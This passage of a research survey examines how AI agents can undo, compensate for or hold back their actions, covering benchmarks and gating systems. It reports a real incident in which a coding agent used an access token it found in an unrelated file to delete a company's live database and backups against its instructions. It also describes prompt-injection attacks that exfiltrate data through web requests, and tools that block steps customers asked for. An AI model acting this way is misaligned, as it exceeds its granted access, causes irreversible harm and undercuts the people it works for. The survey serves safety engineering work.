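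In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. In both variants, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row. The soundness condition does not determine what should have happened, because it relies on a comparison with a run of the dependent action alone, and the row could not have been added without the agent's table. Someone must therefore choose between keeping the row and undoing the agent's work completely.

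Restoring a single value was easier. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked when others had changed different rows, and did nothing when they had changed the same row. Most compensations that write a stored value could include this kind of version check.

These were local tests with invented data, and the researchers chose scenarios likely to expose problems. The later edits always finished before the undo began, so the tests did not cover someone writing to the file between the check and the restoration, which could happen on a busy system. They also did not cover someone reading the agent's text and acting on it elsewhere. If a colleague placed an order based on the agent's mistaken figure, a merge could preserve the colleague's edits to the file but would not cancel the order.

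### What ten minutes can do

Time makes all of this worse. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), writing about computers that check themselves only periodically, warned that damage can spread throughout a system and beyond it while an error goes undetected. An invented model shows how quickly this could happen among agents. One mistaken action triggers two more a minute later, each of those triggers two more after another minute, and so on. After t minutes the total is

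1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1

After ten minutes this comes to 2,047 actions. Suppose that all of them need compensating and that each compensation succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every one succeeds is 0.999²⁰⁴⁷, or about 13%.

| Minutes until the chain stops | Actions to compensate | Chance that all compensations succeed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
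| 2 | 7 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 63 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 511 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 13% | 2 |
| 12 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 8 |

A person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each compensation needs about half an hour to review 63 of them and 17 hours to review 2,047. If the agents keep running during the review, the list roughly doubles every minute. Whoever is on duty therefore has to stop the chain first, and needs the authority to do so before understanding what went wrong. If nobody can be expected to respond within a few minutes, the stop has to be automatic.

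It is better to review both the two or so compensations that fail and every case in which someone changed the record after the agent did. Reviewing only the failures would be quicker, but it would miss some of the damage. Deleting the SQLite table, for example, was a successful compensation by the usual measure, but it destroyed someone's row. If the system keeps version numbers, it can pick out the later changes automatically.

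The growth rate is the model's most important assumption and the one with the least evidence. If each action triggers an average of 1.5 follow-ups instead of two, ten minutes produce about 171 actions, and the chance of a clean undo rises to 84%. With one follow-up each, there are only 11 actions. Below one, the chain tends to die out. Budgets and stock levels also limit real chains, since an agent with €20,000 to spend cannot place thousands of €1,000 orders. But if every action triggered two new ones every minute, rather than only once, ten minutes would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 actions.

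One minute per round may be too slow or too fast. In the Kubernetes case, agent B copied the bad version 1.6 seconds after reading it, whereas a supplier who checks orders by hand might take a day. The model also overstates the work because it treats every action as needing compensation. Some actions would have happened anyway and others commute with the compensation, so neither kind needs compensating, but someone still has to identify them.

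Failures are unlikely to be independent either. If the carrier's cancellation service is down, every cancellation sent to it fails. In the extreme case, where all 2,047 compensations succeed or fail together, the chance of complete success is 99.9% instead of 13%, though the expected number of failures is still about two. Failures with a common cause are also easier to repair, because one call to the carrier may resolve hundreds of them, while unrelated failures each need their own investigation.

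## Can language-model agents run compensations reliably?

The evidence so far supports only a partial yes. An ordinary program can log an agent's tool calls and reverse them in the right order. Choosing the right compensating action and supplying the right details is harder, and several systems leave both tasks to the language model. Few experiments have tested how well models do them. Much of the research on "rollback" for agents deals with the easier problem of restoring the agent's own files and memory.

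### Rewinding the agent

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint, a copy of the system's state that can be restored later, each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint contains the files in the agent's working directory and the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

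In one test, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing any files in the set. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid images. This agent had checkpoints, so it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs to the library and met all ten requirements. An agent without checkpoints made the same mistake and tried to recreate the damaged files, but its versions did not match the originals.

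Across 82 engineering tasks, checkpoints raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewinding the agent's context but leaving the files as they were lowered success to 43.9%, well below the rate for an agent that never rewound. An agent that rewinds after using another company's service is in much the same position, because its context returns to an earlier point while the changes it made through the service remain.

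Zhuang and colleagues state that their system cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. Suppose the manufacturer's agent in the parts order rewinds to just before it booked the carrier. The booking disappears from its context, but the carrier still has it and will send the truck. AgentRewind restores earlier tool results from its log without calling the tools again, so the rewind itself does not repeat any bookings. The agent may still book a second truck when it carries on, unless its note mentions the first one.

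The underlying reason is that neither the platform nor the application owns the state of an external service, as *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out. Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private working directory can meet all three, but the carrier's booking meets none, because the manufacturer has no copy of the carrier's database and cannot write to it, and the carrier has already set a truck aside.

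Rewinding an agent also requires deciding what it should remember. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. For example, "the configuration file is fixed" is no longer true once the old file is back. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. However, the agent has to remember outside effects, such as a truck it has booked, because they remain in place after a rewind.

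The word "transaction" can hide this limit. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) define a unit of agent work whose effects, including external actions, are rolled back or compensated by the system if the work fails. But the system they built is a data-analysis agent that checks each step and, if one fails, discards its workspace changes and tries again. It scored 10.6% better than existing agents, including Claude Code, on the quality of its analysis, which is little evidence of how reliably an agent could cancel a truck booking.

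Even rollback in this broad sense is rare in the literature. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, calls it the rarest capability. The survey found more research on how agents build up and retrieve stored information than on how they control or recover it. It does not claim to cover the whole field, and it deals mainly with research papers, so commercial products may differ.

### Who finds the compensation?

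To cancel the truck booking, someone has to know which tool to use, supply the right booking number and run the cancellation at the right point in the sequence. These tasks existed long before language models. *A Framework for Goal-Based Semantic Compensation in Agent Systems* (Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao, 2009) treats compensation as a goal, which leaves the agent some freedom in how to reach it.

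*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related 2005 paper by Unruh's group as a precedent for today's systems. The 2005 paper argued that many agent systems cannot recover consistently in the strict sense and should aim for an acceptable state by combining retries and compensation. For the parts order, an acceptable state might be one with no truck, no reserved budget and a €200 fee. The drawback was that developers had to write most of the recovery logic themselves.

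SagaLLM hands much of that work to a language model. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, explain it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000:

1. The model proposes itineraries, and the user picks one.
2. The system turns the itinerary into a saga of five bookings and pairs each with a cancellation.
3. As the bookings run, the system records their inputs, their results and which bookings depend on which. Separate validation agents check the results.
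4. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order, and the model replans the affected part of the trip.

Perera and colleagues point out that the model does three error-prone jobs: writing the code that carries out the plan, finding the cancellation for each booking and working out which inputs the cancellation needs. If the traveller has two hotel bookings and the model passes on the wrong reference number, the cancellation will succeed but for the wrong booking.

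In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 on four scheduling problems. The models only wrote timetables, so the tests did not involve cancelling real bookings. In one problem, a driver had to collect two wedding guests from an airport, and an accident at 1:00 tripled travel times on the airport roads. DeepSeek R1 then planned for the driver to leave for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of what has happened will also have trouble undoing it, which is a good reason to keep the record outside the model, as SagaLLM does. The evidence for SagaLLM itself is weaker. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they give no success rates and describe o1's plan as feasible too.

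STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud software, gives the model much less say in the undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a repair agent that works as follows:

1. The agent gets the exclusive right to change the cluster, and the system records the current state.
2. It runs a repair of at most 20 commands.
3. The system compares a severity score from before and after the repair. The score is a weighted sum of alerts, breaches of service agreements and lost capacity.
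4. If the score is no worse, the changes stay. If it is worse, an undo agent goes back through a stack of recorded changes, latest first, and restores each earlier state.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a fault has a severity of 15, a repair with a bad software image raises it to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15. The undo agent makes no decisions, and they call it "arguably not intelligent". It can work this way because STRATUS allows only actions that have an undo. It rejects other actions or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Kubernetes also helps because it works towards a described state, so an old description can serve as an undo.

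STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of repair problems, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, all now old models. Its safety proof assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues concede is difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with external systems. The proof also covers only the severity before and after a repair, and leaves out the peak of 30 in between, which is hidden from the other agents but which customers could notice.

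RAC is a layer between an agent and its tools, and developers can add it without rewriting the agent:

1. RAC logs every tool call before it runs, and logs the result afterwards.
2. If a call returns an error that looks temporary, RAC waits and retries.
3. If retrying does not help, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If the alternative fails too, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and runs the compensations in reverse.
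5. It adds a summary to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

A developer can give RAC a list of compensations. A tool's maker can also name its compensation in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to agents. For example, the description of a flight-booking tool can name the tool that cancels bookings. RAC asks the language model for a compensation only if neither source names one. It obtains the compensation's inputs in a similar way, and if nobody has specified them, the model looks for the confirmation number among earlier results.

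| Job | SagaLLM | STRATUS | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the compensation | Language model | Built into the tools | Developer or toolmaker, otherwise language model |
| Supply its inputs | Language model, from saved records | Recorded state | Developer, otherwise language model |
| Put the steps in order | Stack in code that the model wrote | Stack | Program, from the log |

### What happened when a group booking failed

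In May 2026, Perera and colleagues published tests comparing RAC with SagaLLM and two plain LangGraph agents, one of which had extra instructions and examples for recovering from failures. All four systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried each problem three times. In the main tests, RAC had no list of compensations, so the model had to find them.

The easier problems came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service:

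| Domain | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

An agent could succeed here by completing the task or by declining it without leaving side effects. The benchmark separates the two only for telecom, where RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM completed 2%. SagaLLM's perfect telecom score therefore came almost entirely from declining tasks, which is safe but does not show that a system can undo its actions.

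Geng and Chang's REALM-Bench has harder planning problems, including the wedding problem. Perera and colleagues used five whose descriptions list the possible failures. The plain agent solved all five in every run, so RAC could not have solved more. On the basic wedding problem, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took nearly 11 minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. The published results are inconsistent on one of the five problems, where RAC succeeds three times out of three in one table and once in another.

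The researchers then added three problems with failures that the description did not mention. In two of them, a machine breaks down, temporarily or permanently. In the third, the agent books separate flights for three people, and the test always makes the third booking fail, so the agent must cancel the first two. The researchers also ran these problems with GPT-5.4, which they called the most advanced model with full reasoning.

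| Problem | Model | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Temporary breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Permanent breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
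| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The group booking is the most informative of the three because it cannot reach a good outcome without compensation. An agent can handle the temporary breakdown by retrying. On the permanent breakdown, RAC recorded no compensations in its Gemini runs, and the plain agent with GPT-5.4 coped without RAC.

The main evidence on compensation is therefore three runs per model. Two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. If RAC and the plain agent were equally good at the group booking, RAC would still get both successes by chance about one time in five. The drop from two successes to none with GPT-5.4 could also be chance, although Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations caused it.

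On the other REALM-Bench problems, giving RAC a correct list of compensations did not change its success rates with Gemini. The same test could have narrowed down why the group booking failed, but the paper does not report one. It is therefore unclear whether the model picked the wrong cancellation, passed on the wrong booking reference or failed in some other way. RAC also recorded 15 compensations on this problem with Gemini, when a clean run needs only two. The agent may have restarted the booking after each rollback.

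In an extra run on the permanent breakdown, with the limits on tokens and planning rounds removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The run was simulated, but at €200 per cancelled truck the compensations would have cost €6.8 million. A limit on the number of compensations is a simple safeguard for any agent that can replan after a failure.

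The comparison is somewhat unfair to SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to work and got no reply when they wrote to Chang and Geng. They repaired the code, changed the prompts and implemented part of the method from its description. The results therefore partly reflect their reconstruction, which they have published so that others can check it. They also designed RAC and the three extra problems.

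### What RAC leaves behind

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. RAC would be unusable if it raised an error every time a program printed something. They acknowledge that the assumption needs more work.

In the parts order, RAC would fail at step 3 if the supplier offered no tool for deleting a drawing. It would skip that step, cancel the truck, release the budget and report a successful rollback, even though the supplier still had the drawing. STRATUS has the opposite rule and would refuse to send the drawing, so the supplier could never start cutting. Other systems, such as Atomix, hold back irreversible actions until the rest of the task is settled.

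RAC's published pseudocode also stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and reports an error to the user. If the carrier's cancellation service were down, the €20,000 in the manufacturer's budget would stay reserved, even though releasing it does not depend on the carrier. RAC always rolls back the whole task, even if only one part of it needs undoing.

Another problem arises when a step succeeds but its reply is lost. RAC marks a call that returns an error as failed and rolls back only completed calls. But *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. The carrier may have booked the truck just before the connection dropped. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) adds that the system then cannot determine whether it needs to compensate. Sending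 a cancellation just in case is often harmless, but refunding a payment that never arrived gives money away.

### Lost replies and newer models

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in October 2026 with two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. They used 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. The agent did each task once normally and once with a fault, in which the service carried out a request but the reply never arrived. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and two agent frameworks, and measured recovery only where the normal run had succeeded.

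Gemini completed 81% of the normal runs and GLM 78%. When a reply was lost and the software around the model automatically resent the request, Gemini recovered in only 21% of cases and GLM in 22%. Resending caused a duplicate action, such as a second charge, in 66% of Gemini's trials and 51% of GLM's. A more capable model does not necessarily help in this set-up, because the software resends the request without involving the model.

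Attaching idempotency keys to the requests raised recovery to only 33%, because just three of the 12 services checked the keys. When the researchers changed all 12 services to check them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Keeping a log only on the agent's side made almost no difference, because the log could not show whether the service had acted. Recovery in that case was 22%. Most of the improvement required changes to the services, which the agent's owner often does not control.

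The timing of the fault matters a great deal as well. The researchers compared three kinds of timing on four of the tasks, and added a method that checks the service's state before retrying:

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Log on the agent's side | 77% | 0% | 46% |
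| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The 26% came from a single cloud task, in which the agent could see that the new service already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a task that used Git, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file that blocked the retry. In another task, the check could not detect a half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. Checking before retrying therefore helps only if the agent can see what the service has done and has a way to repair it.

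The thousands of runs make these percentages look more precise than they are, because the runs repeat the same 12 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 21% is about 3% to 44%. Sah and colleagues also left sagas out of the comparison, because their services had no compensating actions registered in advance, and they did not test faults during a compensation. Their results show that recent models still need help with an ambiguous failure, but they don't measure how well those models choose and run compensations. The group booking with GPT-5.4 tests this more directly, but it is older and much smaller.

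*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that the services themselves need redesigning, because their makers expected human customers who send few requests and usually intend them. It proposes that a service accept an identifier for the whole task, pass it to any other services it calls, and be able to revert everything done under that identifier. The manufacturer's agent could then cancel its order with the carrier without working out which bookings it had made. The carrier would have to build this and agree to let a customer's agent use it.

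## Can irreversible steps be recognised and held back?

Software can hold back an irreversible step if someone has labelled the step correctly and the agent has no other way to carry it out. Neither condition was met on 24 April 2026, when an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms.

### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the events about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system (staging) when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at the company's hosting provider, Railway. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created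 that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and its backups.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive Git commands that the user had not requested. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in both environments, which would make this an easy mistake.

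Crane initially believed the newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data the same weekend. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and both Crane and Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

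Railway's explanation, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have set up no backups of their own. The deletion had spread to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable in the user interface, but Railway could still restore the data. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend without proper records, and presumably some work to reconcile the bookings that customers had re-entered by hand with the recovered ones.

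Whether the deletion was reversible depended on how someone requested it. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. A label such as "deleting a volume is reversible" would have been right only for the dashboard.

### Holding an email until the bookings are safe

Gating means holding an action back until the rest of the task is ready for it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a gate that sits between agents and their tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that states which resources the tool touches, how to undo its effect if that is possible, and which class the effect belongs to:

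| Effect class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Hotel reservation | The tool runs at once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Change to data in memory | Atomix stores the change and replies that it is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Atomix holds the call and replies that it is queued | Atomix drops the call |

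Mohammadi and colleagues explain the process with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent makes the reservations and receives real confirmations from the providers. When it calls the email tool, it receives a queued acknowledgment, a stand-in reply that lets it carry on although no email has gone out.
2. Once every call has returned, the orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, seals the transaction. This fixes the list of everything the task has read or changed. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
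3. Atomix checks that no earlier task is still working on the same resources and that nothing the agent read has changed since.
4. If the check succeeds, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight has failed, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and throws the email away.

The check in step 3 uses numbers. Each transaction T has a place in the overall order, e(T), and each resource r has a frontier, a counter that shows how far the work on that resource has progressed. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has committed or aborted. The commit rule is:

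T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

Suppose transaction 5 is moving a hotel reservation to another date while transaction 7 prepares an email that states the date. Transaction 7 finishes first, but the frontier for the reservation cannot reach 7 while transaction 5 is open, so Atomix holds the email. If transaction 5 then commits the new date, Atomix finds that transaction 7 read the old date, aborts it and has the agent retry, so the guest receives one email with the correct date.

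This produces much the same order as the pivot rule, without anyone planning it. The agent can call the email tool second out of four, and the email is still sent last. The rule's limit of one pivot also applies. Atomix releases two irreversible steps one after the other, and if the second fails permanently, it can only stop and record what happened. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this, because mail servers and most web services cannot promise a commit in advance.

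### How well did the gate work?

The most direct test used a real mail and webhook receiver. (A webhook is an automatic message from one program to another.) The researchers made a task fail for five different reasons, 100 times each, and counted how many emails went out that should not have:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
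| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm/cancel, adapted to the email tool | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback, adapted to the email tool | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a matching test, all the methods sent the 500 valid emails, so none achieved its score by blocking everything. The saga's result follows from its design, since no compensation can unsend an email. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and reruns the work, sent emails when it repeated calls after an error or a timeout. Two older methods matched Atomix, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

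A second test measured recovery from faults. An agent running GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, while the test software made 30% of the tool calls go wrong. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task and left no duplicates or other residue. Atomix succeeded cleanly in 57% of the tasks, checkpoint replay in 53% and the saga in 7%. The gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay is one task, which is statistically a tie. The other five methods succeeded cleanly in 0% to 7% of the tasks.

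The gap between Atomix and the saga depends heavily on how the faults arrive. When 10% of calls failed independently, Atomix scored 73% and the saga 37%. When faults came in bursts of three at a similar overall rate, they scored 67% and 43%, and an agent with no transactions scored 60%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own version of each rival method. They describe the fault rates as a way to apply stress and don't claim that real services fail so often. The 7% is therefore a poor guide to how sagas perform in ordinary use.

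The result of zero invalid emails sent in the email test depends on correct labels. When the email tool was in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails because it never held them. In a separate set of 200 trials, a wrong effect class in the adapter let 17 irreversible actions through. When an adapter listed too few of the resources its tool touched, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. Listing too many only caused extra waiting, so a developer who is unsure whether a tool touches a resource should list it.

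Atomix also controls only the calls that pass through its adapters. The agent at PocketOS sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found on disk, so an adapter around the approved Railway tool would not have intercepted it. A token with fewer rights would have stopped the request, but the two companies disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

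### Checking whether the action should happen at all

If the agent's request had gone through Atomix with the right label, Atomix would have queued the deletion, waited for the rest of the task and then deleted the database, because nothing had failed. Atomix prevents irreversible actions from going out too early, but it does not check whether they are a good idea. When the researchers submitted 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed them all. It rejected all of them after the researchers added a separate check that runs just before the commit.

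Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, make such a check part of the commit condition:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon lets a task commit only if three conditions hold at that moment. The task as a whole must be consistent with what the user currently wants, what the agent has permission to do and what the organisation's policy allows. All external effects, such as messages, must still be waiting in an outbox. Cordon must also still be able to reverse the local writes and deletions the agent has made in a private copy of its workspace.

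Validity covers the whole task because steps that each look harmless can be harmful together. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and writing to colleagues are both routine. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

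Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they had built to include such risks. An unprotected agent took the harmful action every time. The researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 beforehand and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows follow the same categories of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks outside those categories.

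Cordon also makes the gate harder to bypass. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access unless the tool's description specifies it. That could have blocked the request at PocketOS. However, a coding agent that regularly deploys software to Railway would need access to Railway's address, so blocking the request would again depend on the policy.

### Who decides what counts as irreversible?

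The Model Context Protocol already lets a tool's maker attach annotations, which are hints that the tool only reads data, may destroy something or interacts with the outside world. The protocol includes a warning that users should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. No annotation exists for an action that can be reversed for a €200 fee.

Waghmare and Sufi drew up finer classes and applied them, with help from AI, to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the protocol:

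| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside | 333 | Run it |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | 31 | Run it, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | 18 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
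| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | 115 | Never run it without authorisation |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class (R4). Only 18 (9%) are compensable, the class that sagas are designed for. These figures count each tool once, however often agents use it. They also reflect a strict disclosure rule, which puts a tool that sends content to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the message later, since the recipients may already have read it.

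The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi, one of its creators, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of those ratings, about half, matched the registry. Sufi chose a more cautious class for 67 tools and a less cautious one for six. The sample deliberately included every restorable and compensable tool, where disagreement is more likely, so the match rate for the whole registry could be higher. However, independent reviewers might agree with the registry less often than Sufi did.

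The biggest disagreement was over exact restoration. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class. Some differences arose from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it. Such questions often can't be settled for a tool as a whole. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

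The protocol's hints would not be enough to identify irreversible steps. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with registry labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them. If a company required approval for anything compensable or harder to undo, and relied on the hints, 20 tools that need approval under the registry's labels would run without it, and 41 others would trigger requests that are unnecessary under those labels. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry had hints marking them as read-only.

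Labels can also go out of date. A few days after the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface so that a volume deleted through it also stays recoverable for 48 hours. A label that correctly called the tool irreversible in April would have been wrong in May. That error would have been on the side of caution, but if a provider shortened its recovery period, an old label could call a deletion reversible when it no longer was.

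### Does a gate with imperfect labels still help?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. Their gate would have required approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every write and no reads would have done so in 18.

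The 11 additional cases all involved web pages. A request to open a page looks like a read, but the address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. So once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. When web requests were counted as ordinary reads, the gate also scored 18 out of 29. The gain came from a rule that depends on the order of events, which a label on a single tool cannot capture.

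The study used runs that had already happened, so nobody answered the approval requests. The results show when the gate would have interrupted the agent, but a hurried employee might still have approved the attack.

### A score instead of a class

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a reversibility score between 0 and 1. For each type of business, a person writes down which tool undoes which, under what conditions and at what loss. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these entries for a way back and scores each undo step:

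- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under a condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation that leaves a loss scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the author has chosen for losses of that type.
- An irreversible action or an effect on the outside world scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the call completely.

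A small change in the author's numbers can decide whether the agent may book the €1,200 truck from the parts order. Suppose the author sets the loss to the €200 fee's share of the price, about 0.17. If the author is fully confident that the cancellation works, the score is 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 and the agent may book the truck. If the confidence is 0.95, the score falls to 0.79 and POLAR blocks the booking. Sending the confidential drawing scores 0 in any case, so the order could never go ahead.

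Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three types of customer service. The table shows how much it changed the average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Type of service | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
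| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The two strongest models, on the right, did worse in five of their six combinations, plausibly because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the calls that POLAR blocks are correct. Kang and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but have not established it. Another reason may be that POLAR blocks irreversible actions outright, whereas Atomix only delays them. A retail agent cannot finish a task if it is blocked from taking a step the customer has asked for.

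These figures do not show whether POLAR makes agents safer, because the reward measures how well the agent served the customer, not how much harm the refusals prevented. They also do not separate the benefit of searching for a way to undo a step from the effect of blocking more calls. The test did not include the strongest models available today, and the pattern in the table gives some reason to expect that they would lose more than they gain from POLAR.

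### What holding back costs

Atomix itself adds only about eight millionths of a second per step. Most of the delay comes from waiting for other work to finish, and one agent that hangs can hold up everyone who needs the same resource until a time limit expires. Deadlines outside the company keep running during the wait, so a supplier's hold on metal can expire while the acceptance is still in the queue.

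Approvals take more time. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 runs that involved no attack, or about 1.6 per run. The simpler rule would have triggered 1,895. At 30 seconds per request, a company whose agents complete 1,000 such tasks a day would spend 13 hours a day on approvals. Of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

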